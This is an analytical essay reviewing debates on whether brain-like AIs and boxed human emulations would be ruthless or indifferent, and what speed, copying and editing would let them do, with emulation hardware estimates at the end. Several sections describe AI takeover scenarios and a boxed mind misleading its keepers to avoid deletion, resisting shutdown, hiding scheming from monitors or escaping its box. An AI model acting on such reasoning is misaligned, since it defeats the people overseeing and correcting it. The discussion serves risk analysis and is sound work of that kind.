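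To pass, the minds in the box would have to produce new ideas, keep the good ones and build on them. The models might keep their discoveries as notes without otherwise changing. In the discussion under *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes explains why he thinks notes would fail. Suppose a developer removed all linear algebra from a model's training data and then gave the model the textbooks to read. He predicts that the model could not take the subject any further. A language model passes its text through a fixed number of layers each time it produces a word or part of a word. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without understanding matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without knowing what a matrix is, and he thinks a single pass has too few layers to build all these ideas from nothing. Writing itself an explanation would not help, because the model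 would have to process that text on the next pass just as it processes the textbook. A human student can build on earlier ideas because her brain changes as she studies.

Another participant replies that writing does carry understanding forward, because the last layers can express their results in words, which the first layers process on the next pass. Training could teach a model to write explanations that suit it, detect when one has failed and try another. Someone else finds Byrnes's argument convincing but asks whether a small design change would answer it, such as giving the first layer access to what the last layer had just computed. Nobody had run the linear-algebra experiment at the time of this exchange. Byrnes also relies on reports from early 2026 of models struggling with unfamiliar problems, and such evidence goes out of date quickly. His point about layers describes a real obstacle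 for one design, but a different design might not have it.

The models could instead change themselves as they go. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. A language model would do this by repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Byrnes asks how it would choose what to learn. If it trained on whatever seemed right to it, some mistakes would get in, later ideas would build on them, and over many rounds it would get dumber. It needs an independent check on whether an idea works, and he thinks any such check amounts to a goal. The longer the box stays shut, the more of the model's training comes from pursuing that goal and the less from human writing. If each simulated century added as much training material as the original human text, that text would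 make up about 3% of the total after 30 centuries. Byrnes concludes that whatever passes the test will be a goal-directed searcher, with its human niceness diluted away.

But human inventors passed the test without becoming ruthless. One commenter therefore asks whether an AI could learn by imitation the whole process of human discovery, including the social instincts that restrain people. Byrnes answers that a language model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying an abstract branch of mathematics, but can't imitate the change between the two well enough to invent a field of its own. He may be right about language models. Still, if humans can pass, the test shows at most that open-ended discovery requires goals and search, not that it requires ruthlessness. Byrnes doesn't really dispute this, since he thinks social instincts make the difference. Emulated people in a box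 might pass the same way human inventors did.

### Other routes to competence

Several commenters ask how Byrnes knows that imitation and search are the only options. He allows that hand-written programs can also do impressive things, but doubts that they could reach superintelligence. If another approach could, he says, many people would be working on it and he would have heard. This answer is surprisingly weak, because he rejects the same reasoning when critics use it against his brain-like method, and a third option could be just as hard to find as that method.

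The division between imitating people and pursuing goals has a more immediate problem, which is that an AI could mix the two. One commenter notes that people learn a lot just from being surprised, which is neither imitation nor the pursuit of a goal in any dangerous sense. Another suggests starting with an AI that thinks like a decent, clever human, letting it think for a long time, and training it on its best results. Byrnes again objects that errors would accumulate, but this only questions whether the method would work. If it did, the resulting AI would not obviously be ruthless, and he grants that this might be good news.

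He also says what would count against his view. If a company trained an AI from scratch by rewarding success at tasks, without any imitation, and the result wasn't psychopathic, he would definitely be confused. He would probably be confused if a model had so much of this training that its written reasoning no longer resembled any language and it still wasn't psychopathic. He deserves credit for naming these results in advance. They also show how much his prediction depends on imitation having almost no influence left. If a system relied about equally on imitation and search, neither safe nor dangerous behavior would settle the argument.

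### Planning with scruples

The program that drugged the tea was ruthless because its score counted only the outcome. Suppose its makers took 50 points off any plan that the woman had not agreed to. The drug would then score 49 and the holiday 75, so the program would search just as hard as before but book the holiday.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes accepts that a mind can combine preferences about the future with preferences about how it gets there. He calls this "impure consequentialism" and disagrees with those who expect the concern for outcomes to override all other preferences. His example is the mathematician John von Neumann, who, like every human, cared about more than outcomes. Byrnes thinks a million fast copies of von Neumann could stop anyone from building a rival AI, so even extreme power doesn't seem to require a mind that cares only about outcomes.

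One commenter thinks a clever AI would get around its scruples by finding ways to reach its other goals without technically breaking a rule, much as someone who can't bear to pick up insects will ask somebody else to do it. An AI with a rule against killing might build a successor without that rule. Byrnes replies that people who want to be good friends don't usually reason like this. Someone who built a robot to murder a friend would not feel they had stayed a good friend just because the robot did the killing. The difference seems to be whether the AI dislikes performing an act or cares about the person the act would hurt.

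Another commenter argues that a planner maximises a score based on its own picture of the world, so the score could in principle reward loyalty or promise-keeping. But the commenter warns that a long enough search may find a plan that looks very loyal by the AI's idea of loyalty and isn't loyal at all. The 50-point penalty has the same weakness, because the program might get the woman to agree to the drug by lying about what it does.

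Planning makes a mind exploit whatever its makers forgot to value or described badly. It doesn't make a mind ruthless by itself, but nobody yet knows how to describe concern for people well enough to prevent that. When Byrnes says that such an AI would be ruthless "by default", he means without techniques that nobody has invented yet, so the claim would stop being true if engineers invented them in time.

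### Teaching kindness

The obvious remedy is to reward an AI for behaving well, and evolution may suggest that this works. One commenter argues that humans became kind because other humans were good at spotting false friends. Someone who faked affection and exploited people in secret would have to keep track of two stories and would probably end up with fewer real friends. Keepers could watch an AI much more closely than people watch each other, because they can see everything it does, look inside it and stage tests. This pressure might therefore produce similar kindness in an AI, even through a different internal mechanism.

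Byrnes gives several answers, some stronger than others. He points out that evolution shaped the brain's reward function over many generations, whereas AI programmers normally write the reward function and leave it alone. They could change that practice, though. He also argues that a ruthless AI could copy any kind act that earned a reward, so rewarding kind acts would never favour a sincerely kind AI over a ruthless one. He thinks humans escaped this problem because evolution had no way to give them a ruthless desire for grandchildren, and because they are too poor at long-term planning to have made good use of one. As for the two stories, he says people find lying emotionally tiring but not intellectually hard, since they can discuss a television character and the actor who plays him in the same conversation.

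This is persuasive about an AI that can already tell when somebody is watching, but less so about a clumsy one early in training, which might find honesty easier than a convincing pretence. Byrnes suspects that even such an AI would learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because people react to how it comes across. He also doesn't expect much help from tools that read an AI's thoughts. If they revealed that it was scheming, its makers could delete it and train another, which would turn out the same, or they could train it until the tools stopped detecting scheming, which might only teach it to hide its thoughts.

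People who work with language models tend to be more hopeful. One of them sees a better than 50% chance that a good character, taught early and kept up by further lessons, would survive the training that makes a model more capable. Byrnes replies that further learning would dilute the character lessons, but if one lesson in five always concerned character, their share would stay at 20% however long the model went on learning. It is still unclear whether the lessons would teach the model to be kind or only to look kind.

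Byrnes would rather build the social instincts in. The AI would need internal concepts for human feelings that its programmers could find and label, a habit of paying attention to people, and a reward that responded to what it believed they felt. Because this reward would depend on the AI's thoughts about people as well as its visible behaviour, it is meant to keep the AI from learning only to avoid getting caught. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he revises his earlier view that it would help to stop updating an AI's values partway through its training. He now thinks that doing this alone leads to things like phobias and aversion to risk, and that kindness comes from rewarding the right thing, such as the belief that somebody else is happy.

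The plan he currently favours is an AI that takes pride in finding out the truth and telling people about it, even when they would rather not hear it. He hopes this pride could grow out of an inborn dislike of confusion, as he thinks his own did. Rewarding the AI whenever a particular person approved of it would be simpler, but the AI might learn to flatter that person. He has gone back and forth on whether pride would last in an AI far more powerful than anyone who could shame it. For now he thinks it could, but only if the motives developed in the right way. He calls this the best plan he has, but he expects it to fail.

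The human example may not apply to machines. For all Byrnes knows, producing a decent person takes a childhood in a human body, among other humans and at human speed, and nobody could practically give an AI such a childhood. An emulated adult would remember having had one, but he still expects emulations to share some of these problems, particularly if they became far more powerful than everyone else or invented technology unlike anything they had known.

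## Why would indifference be dangerous, and how would malice differ?

An indifferent mind has no wish to hurt anybody, so any harm it does must be a by-product of something else it wants. People often do this kind of harm. A builder who drains a pond to put up a warehouse kills the frogs without having anything against them. Yudkowsky (2008) makes the best-known version of this point about AI in *Artificial Intelligence in global risk*, writing that an AI neither hates nor loves people, but they are made of atoms it can use for something else.

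The AI in that passage is already strong enough to rebuild the solar system with molecular machines. Anything it did on that scale would kill people unless it took care not to. The line would apply to a mind on one computer in a sealed building only if that mind became much stronger.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, explains why a powerful and completely indifferent AI would not leave people alone and mine asteroids instead. It could mine the asteroids and still burn the Earth's plants and animals for energy, as long as they held more energy than it took to collect them. If it surrounded the sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze. People could also interfere with it, for example by building another superintelligence, and Soares thinks killing people would be easier than guarding against whatever they built next.

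A boxed mind has more reason to harm people because they can interfere with it than because it could use their atoms. Its keepers can pause, edit or delete it, so almost anything it wants gives it a reason to mislead them. A commenter on a 2016 exchange between Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan similarly fears that the first person to become an emulation would see any later one as a threat and would destroy humanity to prevent it. This assumes that the emulation would edit out its own morality as soon as that got in the way. But someone who cares about people has a good reason not to make that edit, so this scenario is much more plausible for an emulation that was already indifferent.

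### How much care is enough?

A simple model shows how indifference differs from both kindness and malice. Let w be the weight an agent gives to other people's welfare. Then

value of an act = gain to the agent + w × effect on others

and the agent acts if the total is above zero. Suppose an act would gain the agent 10 and harm others by 100.

| w | Value of the act | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
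| 0 (indifferent) | 10 − 0 = 10 | Acts |
| 0.05 (cares slightly) | 10 − 5 = 5 | Acts |
| 0.2 (cares more) | 10 − 20 = −10 | Refrains |
| −0.1 (malicious) | 10 + 10 = 20 | Acts, and would do so without the gain |

The agent that cares slightly would give up 1 to sound an alarm that helped a sick keeper by 100, which the indifferent agent would not do. But the slightly caring agent would still go ahead with the harmful act, because its gain of 10 exceeds the 5 it subtracts for the harm. The malicious agent values the harm itself at 10, so it would accept a loss of up to 10 to cause it, even if it gained nothing else.

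The break-even weight is the gain divided by the harm, here 0.1, so an agent with less to gain needs less care to hold back. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, uses this kind of reasoning against Soares in the comments. He guesses that killing everyone would increase a very powerful AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. A trillionth of what humanity has is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend far more than that on the environment or on gods they don't believe in. In the model, if the gain fell from 10 to 0.001, a weight of just over 0.00001 would be enough to stop the agent.

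Soares answers that he was only explaining what a wholly indifferent AI would do. He also thinks that making an AI care a tiny bit is almost as hard as making it care properly. Even an AI with a slight fondness for something like humans, he thinks, might replace humans with a version it liked better. His point about difficulty is weaker for an emulation, since a copied person would normally start out caring about people.

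Christiano still puts the chance of billions of deaths in an AI takeover at about 50%, mainly because an AI might be fighting other AIs, or be too weak to win without threatening or killing people. In those situations it would gain a lot from doing harm, so caring slightly about people would not stop it. An emulation that expected its keepers to delete it would also have a lot to gain. Slight care might therefore protect people once a mind had everything it wanted, but not while it was still trying to get out of the box.

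The model leaves out a lot. A real person can love a sister and hate a guard, which would require two different weights, and may refuse to lie whatever the totals are. But the model shows why indifference is dangerous only where interests conflict. If an act harms others and gains the indifferent agent nothing, it has zero value to the agent, who therefore has no reason to do it.

### Trade, threats and distance

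People have several ways of dealing with someone who doesn't care about them, but most work less well on someone who hates them. One is to threaten punishment. A 20% chance of losing 60 is an expected loss of 12, which would deter the indifferent agent in the example but not the malicious one, who values the act at 20.

Trade works in a similar way. The indifferent agent would accept a deal that gave it 5 and other people 100, since it doesn't mind their doing well. The malicious agent would turn the deal down, because it would count their gain as a loss of 10 to itself, which outweighs the 5. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, thinks that an AI obsessed with making paperclips could work for wages and spend them on paperclips, but that there is probably no negotiating with one with the aims of the serial killer Jeffrey Dahmer. A mildly malicious agent would still accept a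 deal if its own gain were large enough.

Moving away from an indifferent agent also helps, because people who have nothing it wants and can't interfere with it are safe. Distance helps less against a malicious agent. If hurting people far away meant a loss of 8 and brought no other benefit, the malicious agent in the example would still gain 2 overall.

Indifference is still hard to manage. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) uses game theory to show how humans and AIs could end up in a destructive conflict even if neither hates the other. A company that owns an AI sharing 40% of the company's goals would rather replace it with one sharing 80%. The AI can't achieve its goals after a shutdown, so it resists, which gives people more reason to shut it down. Each side then does best by disabling the other first, although both would be better off at peace.

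Salib and Goldstein argue that threats do little to deter the AI because it already expects to be shut down. Suppose it puts the chance of deletion at 90% if it behaves and 95% if it rebels. If deletion is a loss of 60, rebelling raises its expected loss by only 3. Keepers who plan to delete an emulation at the end of an experiment have the same problem.

Salib and Goldstein argue that a promise not to shut the AI down wouldn't solve this either, because people couldn't credibly commit to keeping that promise as AIs grew more capable. They would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue, so that both sides could profit from many small exchanges. If an attack would gain an AI 10 and trade earns it 1 a month, the AI gains more from peace as long as it expects the trade to last more than ten months. This depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect that they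 will for longer than many think, since an AI that is better at everything may still prefer to spend its time on its most valuable work and pay people to do the rest.

If that stopped being true, neither trade nor threats would restrain an indifferent agent. It would spare people only where they weren't worth using or removing. Soares compares this to the fate of horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the car arrived. Many of the remaining horses are alive because somebody likes them. A malicious agent that no longer needed anyone would also lose its reasons for restraint, but it would still have a reason to seek people out, and perhaps to keep them alive.

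### Why malice could be worse

An AI that wants people's atoms has no reason to make them suffer for longer than it takes to get the atoms, but a sadist does. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, worry that advanced technology might let a sadistic human ruler create suffering on an unprecedented scale. If the ruler also controlled the whole world and could live forever as an upload, nobody would be left to stop the suffering.

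They also expect malevolent people to make more threats and bargain less peacefully, making conflicts more likely to escalate. The most useful threats are terrible ones, and a person who enjoys hurting others has less reason to avoid carrying them out. An indifferent agent might also make threats, but only when it expected to gain from them.

Althaus and Baumann define malevolence more broadly than wanting others to be harmed for its own sake. They count people as malevolent if they have clearly elevated levels of at least some of four traits: Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Only sadism clearly corresponds to a negative w. Callousness is closer to w = 0, so much of their evidence is about a mixture of indifference and malice.

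Althaus and Baumann's main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. All three were responsible for millions of deaths, and the two cite accounts of each taking a personal interest in torture or in watching people die. They admit that historians may notice cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm, and that instability or ideology might explain more than personality does. They also call the evidence connecting malevolent leaders to broader dangers such as great-power war "fairly weak". But the argument that malice would make the worst outcomes worse depends mostly on what a sadist would want to do with unlimited power, and little on that evidence.

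In a brief discussion of emulations, Althaus and Baumann think it would be crucial to screen people for malevolence before uploading them, especially the first few, who might have enormous influence over a world of emulations. Good screening could also make malevolence rarer among emulations than among people. But they warn that competition between emulations might bring malevolence back even if none of the first ones had it.

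The screening would be hard to do well because most tests for these traits are interviews or questionnaires, and a clever person can fake the answers. Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people are callous but have good self-control, so they avoid prison and never get a diagnosis. To identify such people, Althaus and Baumann suggest asking their former colleagues about them, or developing brain scans that detect pleasure at other people's pain. The makers of an emulation could record everything its simulated brain did, but they would still have to know which activity to look for.

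Malice is probably less likely than indifference in a brain-like AI, because a designer who never thinks about human welfare will by default build an AI that gives it no weight. To be malicious, the AI would need some idea of how people are doing and a desire for them to do badly. Althaus and Baumann suggest, however, that training might favour something like malevolence if it helped AIs compete. Malice is easier to imagine in an emulation, which would have the human capacity for revenge and might have good reason to resent its keepers.

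### What Caplan and Yudkowsky disagreed about

Caplan had challenged people who lose sleep over one disaster to explain why other disasters don't bother them. Yudkowsky replied in March 2016 with a list of claims about AI and asked which Caplan denied. He began with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind can use its intelligence to pursue almost any goal, so an AI won't automatically be nice. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs aren't automatically nice, and said the rest was too full of jargon for him to be sure.

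The next point was instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals give an AI similar reasons to gain resources, improve itself and hide its intentions until it is sure of winning. Yudkowsky's example was an AI that wants only paperclips and doesn't need to hate people to turn them into paperclips. Caplan agreed without elaborating.

He disagreed that AIs might gain ability very quickly or end up far ahead of people. He thought Hanson had won the foom debate, and said he would be grateful if self-driving cars arrived before his younger son was old enough to drive, in ten years. That was somewhat too cautious, since driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several American cities by then, but their arrival doesn't show that a single AI could leap ahead of everyone else.

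Caplan also rejected Yudkowsky's conclusion that unfriendly AI is a critical problem. He wrote that no species is automatically nice, so AIs not being automatically nice was a flimsy reason to worry. The argument needed the stronger premise that AIs have a real chance of being dangerously un-nice. He found that plausible, but only because many governments would build such AIs on purpose, and this prospect frightened him no more than the governments themselves did.

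One commenter objected that since Caplan agrees an AI can do terrible harm without hating anyone, he should expect that somebody could build a dangerous one by accident. The objection is good, but Caplan can partly answer it by saying that an AI with odd goals and roughly human abilities wouldn't be very dangerous. Yudkowsky asked in the comments whether Caplan held this view, or whether he thought only a government would produce something as un-nice as the paperclip AI. Caplan's answers partly fit both views.

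The two men mostly agree about what a sufficiently powerful and indifferent AI would do. They disagree about how powerful it would get and how easily anyone would build it by mistake. Yudkowsky's worry about mistakes is also about power, because an AI that was clever enough and had the wrong goals could stop people from correcting it. He compares a superhuman AI to a space probe on its way to Neptune. Engineers can send the probe a software fix, unless the fault is in the antenna that would receive it.

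Another commenter disputed Caplan's remark that humans aren't automatically nice either. The commenter argued that humans tend to be nice within their groups because they depend on one another, and that a superhuman AI that didn't depend on people would have no such reason to be nice.

### Why most indifferent people harm nobody

Plenty of people care little about strangers and never seriously harm them. Katja Grace, who writes about AI risk, says in *Might law save us from uncaring AI* that even sociopaths are almost as safe to be around as other people, though they cheat more. She understates the danger, given the British figures on psychopathy and violence, but a callous person with enough self-control to plan ahead usually has good reasons to behave.

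Many of those reasons come from the law. Grace describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with the victim whenever the strong attack the weak. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to recruit a majority without being reported, and each recruit has to wonder who the next victims will be. Neither obstacle depends on kindness, so Grace thinks law might work even among AIs that don't care about people.

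Assadi makes a similar argument about Alaska, whose total wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution and take it all. Assadi thinks they refrain partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because nobody would feel that their property was safe afterwards. On this view, the law could protect people even when their labour was worthless. Hanson argued much the same in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), where he compares living among far more capable robots to retiring in a foreign country, since a pensioner there needs the locals to respect property more than to share the pensioner's values.

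It is hard to tell how well the law alone restrains callous people, because today they live among others who mostly do care, and nobody has seen a large society of sociopaths. Grace and Assadi both accept that the argument fails if one agent can defeat everybody else without help, since that agent has no need to recruit anyone or fear being the next victim. Assadi's clearest historical example is Tasmania, where Europeans had vastly better technology than the inhabitants and shared no legal system with them. The Europeans slaughtered many of the inhabitants and removed the survivors to a penal colony.

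Safety among indifferent people depends heavily on nobody being overwhelmingly strong, and also on the indifferent having something to lose. A boxed emulation is much weaker than its keepers at first, but if it has no property and no right to go on existing, the law gives it little reason to keep the peace. Assadi points out that slave revolts have often ended in indiscriminate massacres of free people.

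A thousand copies of one person might trust each other enough to act together without the risk of betrayal that Grace describes. But copies of a truly indifferent person would give no weight to one another's welfare, and each would know this about the rest, so they might need the law as much as anyone.

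## What could an emulated human do that a prisoner could not, and what would limit it?

Indifferent people are mostly safe to live among because none of them can overpower everyone else. An emulation starts with the abilities of one human, so it would be no more dangerous than an indifferent person unless being software made it more powerful. Unlike a prisoner, it might think faster than its guards, exist in many copies, avoid aging, be restored to an earlier saved state, and rewrite its own habits.

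But whoever controls the computer has these powers. An emulation that can't reach its own files can't copy itself or choose its own speed. Its keepers can stop it, rewind it and question it again as if for the first time, which no jailer can do to a prisoner. A boxed emulation is therefore weaker than a human prisoner in some ways, and would become much stronger only if it gained control of its hardware or persuaded its keepers to use these powers for it.

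### Speed

A program can usually run faster on a faster computer. Anna Salamon applies this to an arms race in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman. She says the United States was four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. A country with a similar lead in emulation, and enough hardware to run emulated researchers at 1,000 times human speed, would have 4,000 years of research time before its rival caught up. Salamon hopes the researchers would spend the time making AI safe, but they could equally spend it on weapons.

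Guesses about the possible speed-up vary enormously. The writer Gwern mentions in *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* that comparing the switching speeds of transistors and neurons gives factors like 25 million. Real chips run far below their potential because they would otherwise overheat, and one enthusiast has suggested cooling datacentres full of emulations in the deep sea. A more careful recent estimate, which accounts for the number of chips and the time they need to exchange signals, gives a factor of about five.

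In an old online argument about a mind a million times faster than a person's, one participant expected the mind to go mad waiting for people to finish their sentences. Others replied that it could slow down for conversations and speed up again to read or write. Reading would still be practical, since a connection that carries a gigabyte a second would deliver a kilobyte for each second the mind experienced. At that rate, a three-megabyte book would arrive in about 50 minutes of the mind's time.

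Even a small speed-up would help an emulation in conversation. If a keeper takes a minute to type a message, an emulation running at five times human speed has five minutes to plan its reply, while a prisoner under questioning has a few seconds.

### Copies

The first emulation might cost billions of dollars to make, but a second copy would need only another computer. Salamon points out that if hardware accumulates for years while researchers work on the software, people could go from the first success to billions of copies very quickly. Copying would also save training time. Training 10,000 people for ten years each takes 100,000 years of study, whereas one emulation could study for ten years and then be copied to make 10,000 experts.

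Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs might be able to defeat humanity through numbers, even if no single AI were cleverer than a person. He estimated that the computers used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. A population of that size could do research, earn money and recruit human allies. His estimate assumes that training the AI takes far more computing power than running a copy. The reverse is probably true of an emulation, since nobody has to train it but running each copy means simulating a brain. His more general point about numbers still applies to emulations, because a very large group of ordinary experts can do things that no single genius could.

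Copies might also work together unusually well. Copies of a loyal person, as in Shulman's scenario, would have little reason to fear betrayal, and an employer who knew one would know what the rest were like. Salamon warns that a clan of copies of one person could take over by outcompeting everyone else or by hacking other people's computers.

Hanson objected that twins fight. The comparison is a bit unfair to Shulman, because copies, unlike twins, share everything up to the moment of copying, including their memories. But people with the same character can still have different interests. Two copies of a married man love the same wife, and each may want the faster computer. Copies also become less alike over time. At five times human speed, they would have ten years of separate experience after two years in the outside world. Resetting them every week would prevent this, but they would forget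 what they had learned that week and have to rely on notes.

Shulman's argument is therefore more convincing for a short project that the original person already believed in, while Hanson's is more convincing for a society of copies that lasts for years. A group of copies might need only a short project to escape or seize something valuable.

### Saved states and long lives

Salamon suggests saving an emulation when it is at its most productive and restarting it from that point whenever it tires. A team could begin every working day rested and enthusiastic. Its managers could also test one person repeatedly with different temptations, then give the job to a saved state whose reactions they already knew. Salamon compares this to the Panopticon, a prison design that lets guards watch any inmate at any time, but she thinks this method could make behaviour far more predictable than a building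 could.

Saved states therefore mostly strengthen the keepers. An emulation that controlled its own saved states could rehearse, for instance by trying out an argument on a copy of itself and starting again if the copy saw through it. But it couldn't rewind the keeper, who would remember anything alarming it said in a real conversation.

An emulation also wouldn't age. Gwern gives the example of a person who wants a dozen doctorates, which would use up the best years of a human's life but not an emulation's. A patient emulation could wait for a suspicious keeper to retire. But nobody knows how a human mind would cope with several centuries of memories, and the emulation would survive only as long as somebody kept paying for the computer.

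### Improving the mind itself

Editing may be the greatest of these advantages, but it is also the least certain. Salamon says the brain looks like "spaghetti code", a program so tangled that changing one part tends to break others. She still thinks people could improve it by trial and error, as evolution did, and then immediately copy a good variation to every available machine.

Salamon also mentions varying the copies' education instead of their brains' biology, which would be slower but much safer. A hundred copies could each take a different course in the same subject, and the makers could keep the copy that understood it best. Changing the brain directly might achieve more, but Salamon warns that edited minds could quickly become inhuman.

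Caplan doubts that any of this would lead to a mind that keeps making itself smarter. In the Econlib post *My Superintelligence Skepticism*, he observes that clever adults don't usually get cleverer with age, and that even those who devote their lives to studying intelligence don't seem to. He also argues that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off, so each improvement should be smaller than the one before.

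His observation about clever adults is weak evidence here, since no psychologist has been able to experiment on a thousand copies of their own brain. His second argument is better, but it doesn't show where the gains would level off. Suppose the first round of editing raised a measure of ability by 10 points and each later round added half as much as the one before. The total gain would never exceed 20 points, however many rounds followed. If the first round added 100 points, the total would approach 200, even though the gains shrank at the same rate.

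Caplan has good reason to distrust confident forecasts of runaway improvement, since nobody has seen a human mind improve that way. But most of the danger from copies and speed doesn't depend on such improvement. For example, a thousand copies of a good lawyer would be formidable even if their skills never improved.

### A year of thought every day

Extra thinking time is worth less to someone cut off from the world. Gwern explores how much less by considering a chamber from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*. Its door opens once a day, and a year passes inside between openings. The people inside can't leave early or send messages, and they have only what they brought with them.

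Gwern thinks surprisingly few people would have much use for a room where a year passes for each day outside. Someone who studied there for twelve years would come out twelve days later but twelve years older, having lived in conditions worse than a maximum-security prison. All the food would have to keep for a year. A researcher whose hard drive failed in the first week, or who needed a reply from a colleague, would have to wait until the door opened. Researchers also rely on other people to tell them when they are wrong. Without that, they could spend months on a mistake or on reinventing something already well known in another field. Going in as a group would help only if its members didn't share the same blind spot.

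The chamber would be useful mainly to people trying to beat competitors. A hedge fund might send in its analysts to get a year ahead of the market, and a software company might send in its programmers to fix a long list of bugs. Cheesemakers could also use it to age cheese in a day. For most large calculations, however, renting 365 ordinary servers for a day would be cheaper than running one server in the chamber for a year. Gwern concludes that a world with many such chambers would look much like our own, apart from bursts of progress in a few fields.

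An emulation running 365 times faster than a person might seem to be in the same position, but Gwern finds four differences:

- It can communicate. Replies would seem very slow, but it could work on something else in the meantime or slow itself down to match the people outside.
- The outside world supplies its electricity and spare parts, so it doesn't have to spend its time on survival.
- It can change itself and draw on new resources, while a person in the chamber has to manage with one human brain and whatever is in the luggage.
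- It doesn't age, so a year of study doesn't use up a year of life.

Gwern suspects that people who scoff at the power of a fast emulation are imagining someone stuck in the chamber.

This is a good reply to sceptics who are thinking of an ordinary emulation, but a box restores some of the chamber's limits. Keepers can cut off most of the emulation's communication by allowing only a text terminal, and they can also stop it from changing itself. It would still have its power supply and long life. Gwern's argument is therefore a better reason to fear an emulation with an internet connection than one in a box, although a boxed emulation could still ask its keepers a question without waiting a year for the answer.

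### How much faster the whole job gets

Gwern's explanation of why isolation matters so much is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about jobs in which only one part gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / S)

Here f is the share of the job that is pure thought, and S is how many times faster the emulation thinks. The rest of the job, 1 − f, takes as long as before.

Suppose a project takes a human researcher 100 days, 90 of them spent thinking and 10 spent waiting for a laboratory. An emulation running at 365 times human speed would finish the thinking in about six hours but still wait 10 days for the laboratory, so the project would take about 10.2 days, 9.8 times as fast. At five times human speed, the thinking would take 18 days and the project 28, which is 3.6 times as fast. The project would take at least 10 days at any speed.

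| Share of pure thought (f) | S = 5 | S = 365 | S = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 78.7 | 100.0 |

If half the time a job takes is spent thinking, an emulation that thinks a million times faster would finish it hardly any sooner than one that thinks 365 times faster. Very high speeds help a lot only when the job is almost entirely thought, such as proving a theorem or looking for a flaw in a program the emulation already has. They would help much less with growing bacteria, building a factory, or winning the trust of a keeper who thinks at the ordinary human pace.

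In Yudkowsky's example, an AI emails a DNA sequence to a laboratory and gets a protein back in three days. At a million times human speed, the AI would have the equivalent of more than 8,000 years to think during that wait. But it would still have to wait three days for each protein before it could use the result to design the next.

But a clever emulation could reorganise its work to wait less. It could order a hundred proteins at once instead of one at a time, or keep several projects going. One commenter imagined a fast mind that used other people's software and didn't want to wait what felt like years for them to fix a bug. It would copy the whole program, rewrite it and tell the humans a few seconds later that their version was obsolete. Amdahl's law assumes a fixed way of doing the job, so it understates what a worker could do by finding a different one. Physical experiments would still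 always involve some waiting.

### What one emulation would take to run

The sceptical 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* derives the estimate of about five times human speed from the number of connections in a brain.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the connections between them. A straightforward program would update every synapse 10,000 times a second. At about eight operations per update, that is 80,000 operations a second for each synapse:

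170 trillion × 80,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

The neurons add only about 2%. Nvidia's H100 AI chip can do roughly 67 trillion suitable operations a second, so the program would need about 200,000 of these chips. Fetching the data for every synapse at every step would be a bigger problem, which the author thinks would raise the number of chips to between 400,000 and a million.

Nearly all this computation would be wasted. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second on average, so more than 99.9% of the updates would have no new signal to process. A program that updated a synapse only when a signal reached it could run the whole simulation 10 to 50 times more efficiently. Less precise arithmetic would roughly double the speed again.

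After these savings, the main difficulty is memory. The computer has to store the current state of every synapse, even when the synapse is inactive. Including the extra information needed for long-term learning, this takes about 3.5 petabytes, or 3.5 million gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so one emulation would need about 40,000 chips. Leaving out the weakest synapses might reduce this to 20,000 or even 10,000, but nobody has tested whether a detailed brain simulation still works without them. The central estimate is 20,000 chips. At $2 an hour per chip, an emulation would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year.

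The need to synchronize all these chips limits the emulation's speed. The simulation advances 100 microseconds at a time, and every chip must finish one step before any can start the next. At five times human speed, a step can take no more than 20 microseconds. With 20,000 chips, each has about 4.3 million neurons to calculate, which takes 11 microseconds and leaves nine for exchanging signals. At ten times human speed, a step could take no more than 10 microseconds, which is less than the calculation alone takes.

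This limit is for 20,000 chips, and more chips could raise it. Ten times as many would cut the calculation time to about one microsecond, at a cost of $400,000 an hour. But more chips wouldn't make messages travel faster, and a single message takes about a microsecond to cross the network and return. Above 100 times human speed, each step would have to take less time than that. With today's chips and networks, the speed-ups in Salamon's example and Gwern's chamber therefore seem unachievable for this kind of simulation at any price.

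Even five times human speed may be optimistic. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. Schons reports that the simulation covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of real speed, which means it would have taken about ten hours to run. The chips spent much of that time waiting for messages from one another. The researchers also had to guess most of the wiring from one team member's brain scan, and they gave each neuron an average of only 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The emulation in the memo would have to run 600 times faster than this simulation and in much more detail.

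No published test covers signals passing between tens of thousands of chips in the way the memo proposes. According to the memo, the AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed calculations. The figures are best treated as order-of-magnitude estimates.

They also depend on how much biological detail matters. The calculation divides each neuron into five parts, which could take about 100 times as much computing as treating it as a single point. If single points are enough, an emulation needs less processing power, though it still has to store its synapses. If learning depends on the movements of individual molecules, an emulation could need vastly more computing.

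### How many minds could the world run?

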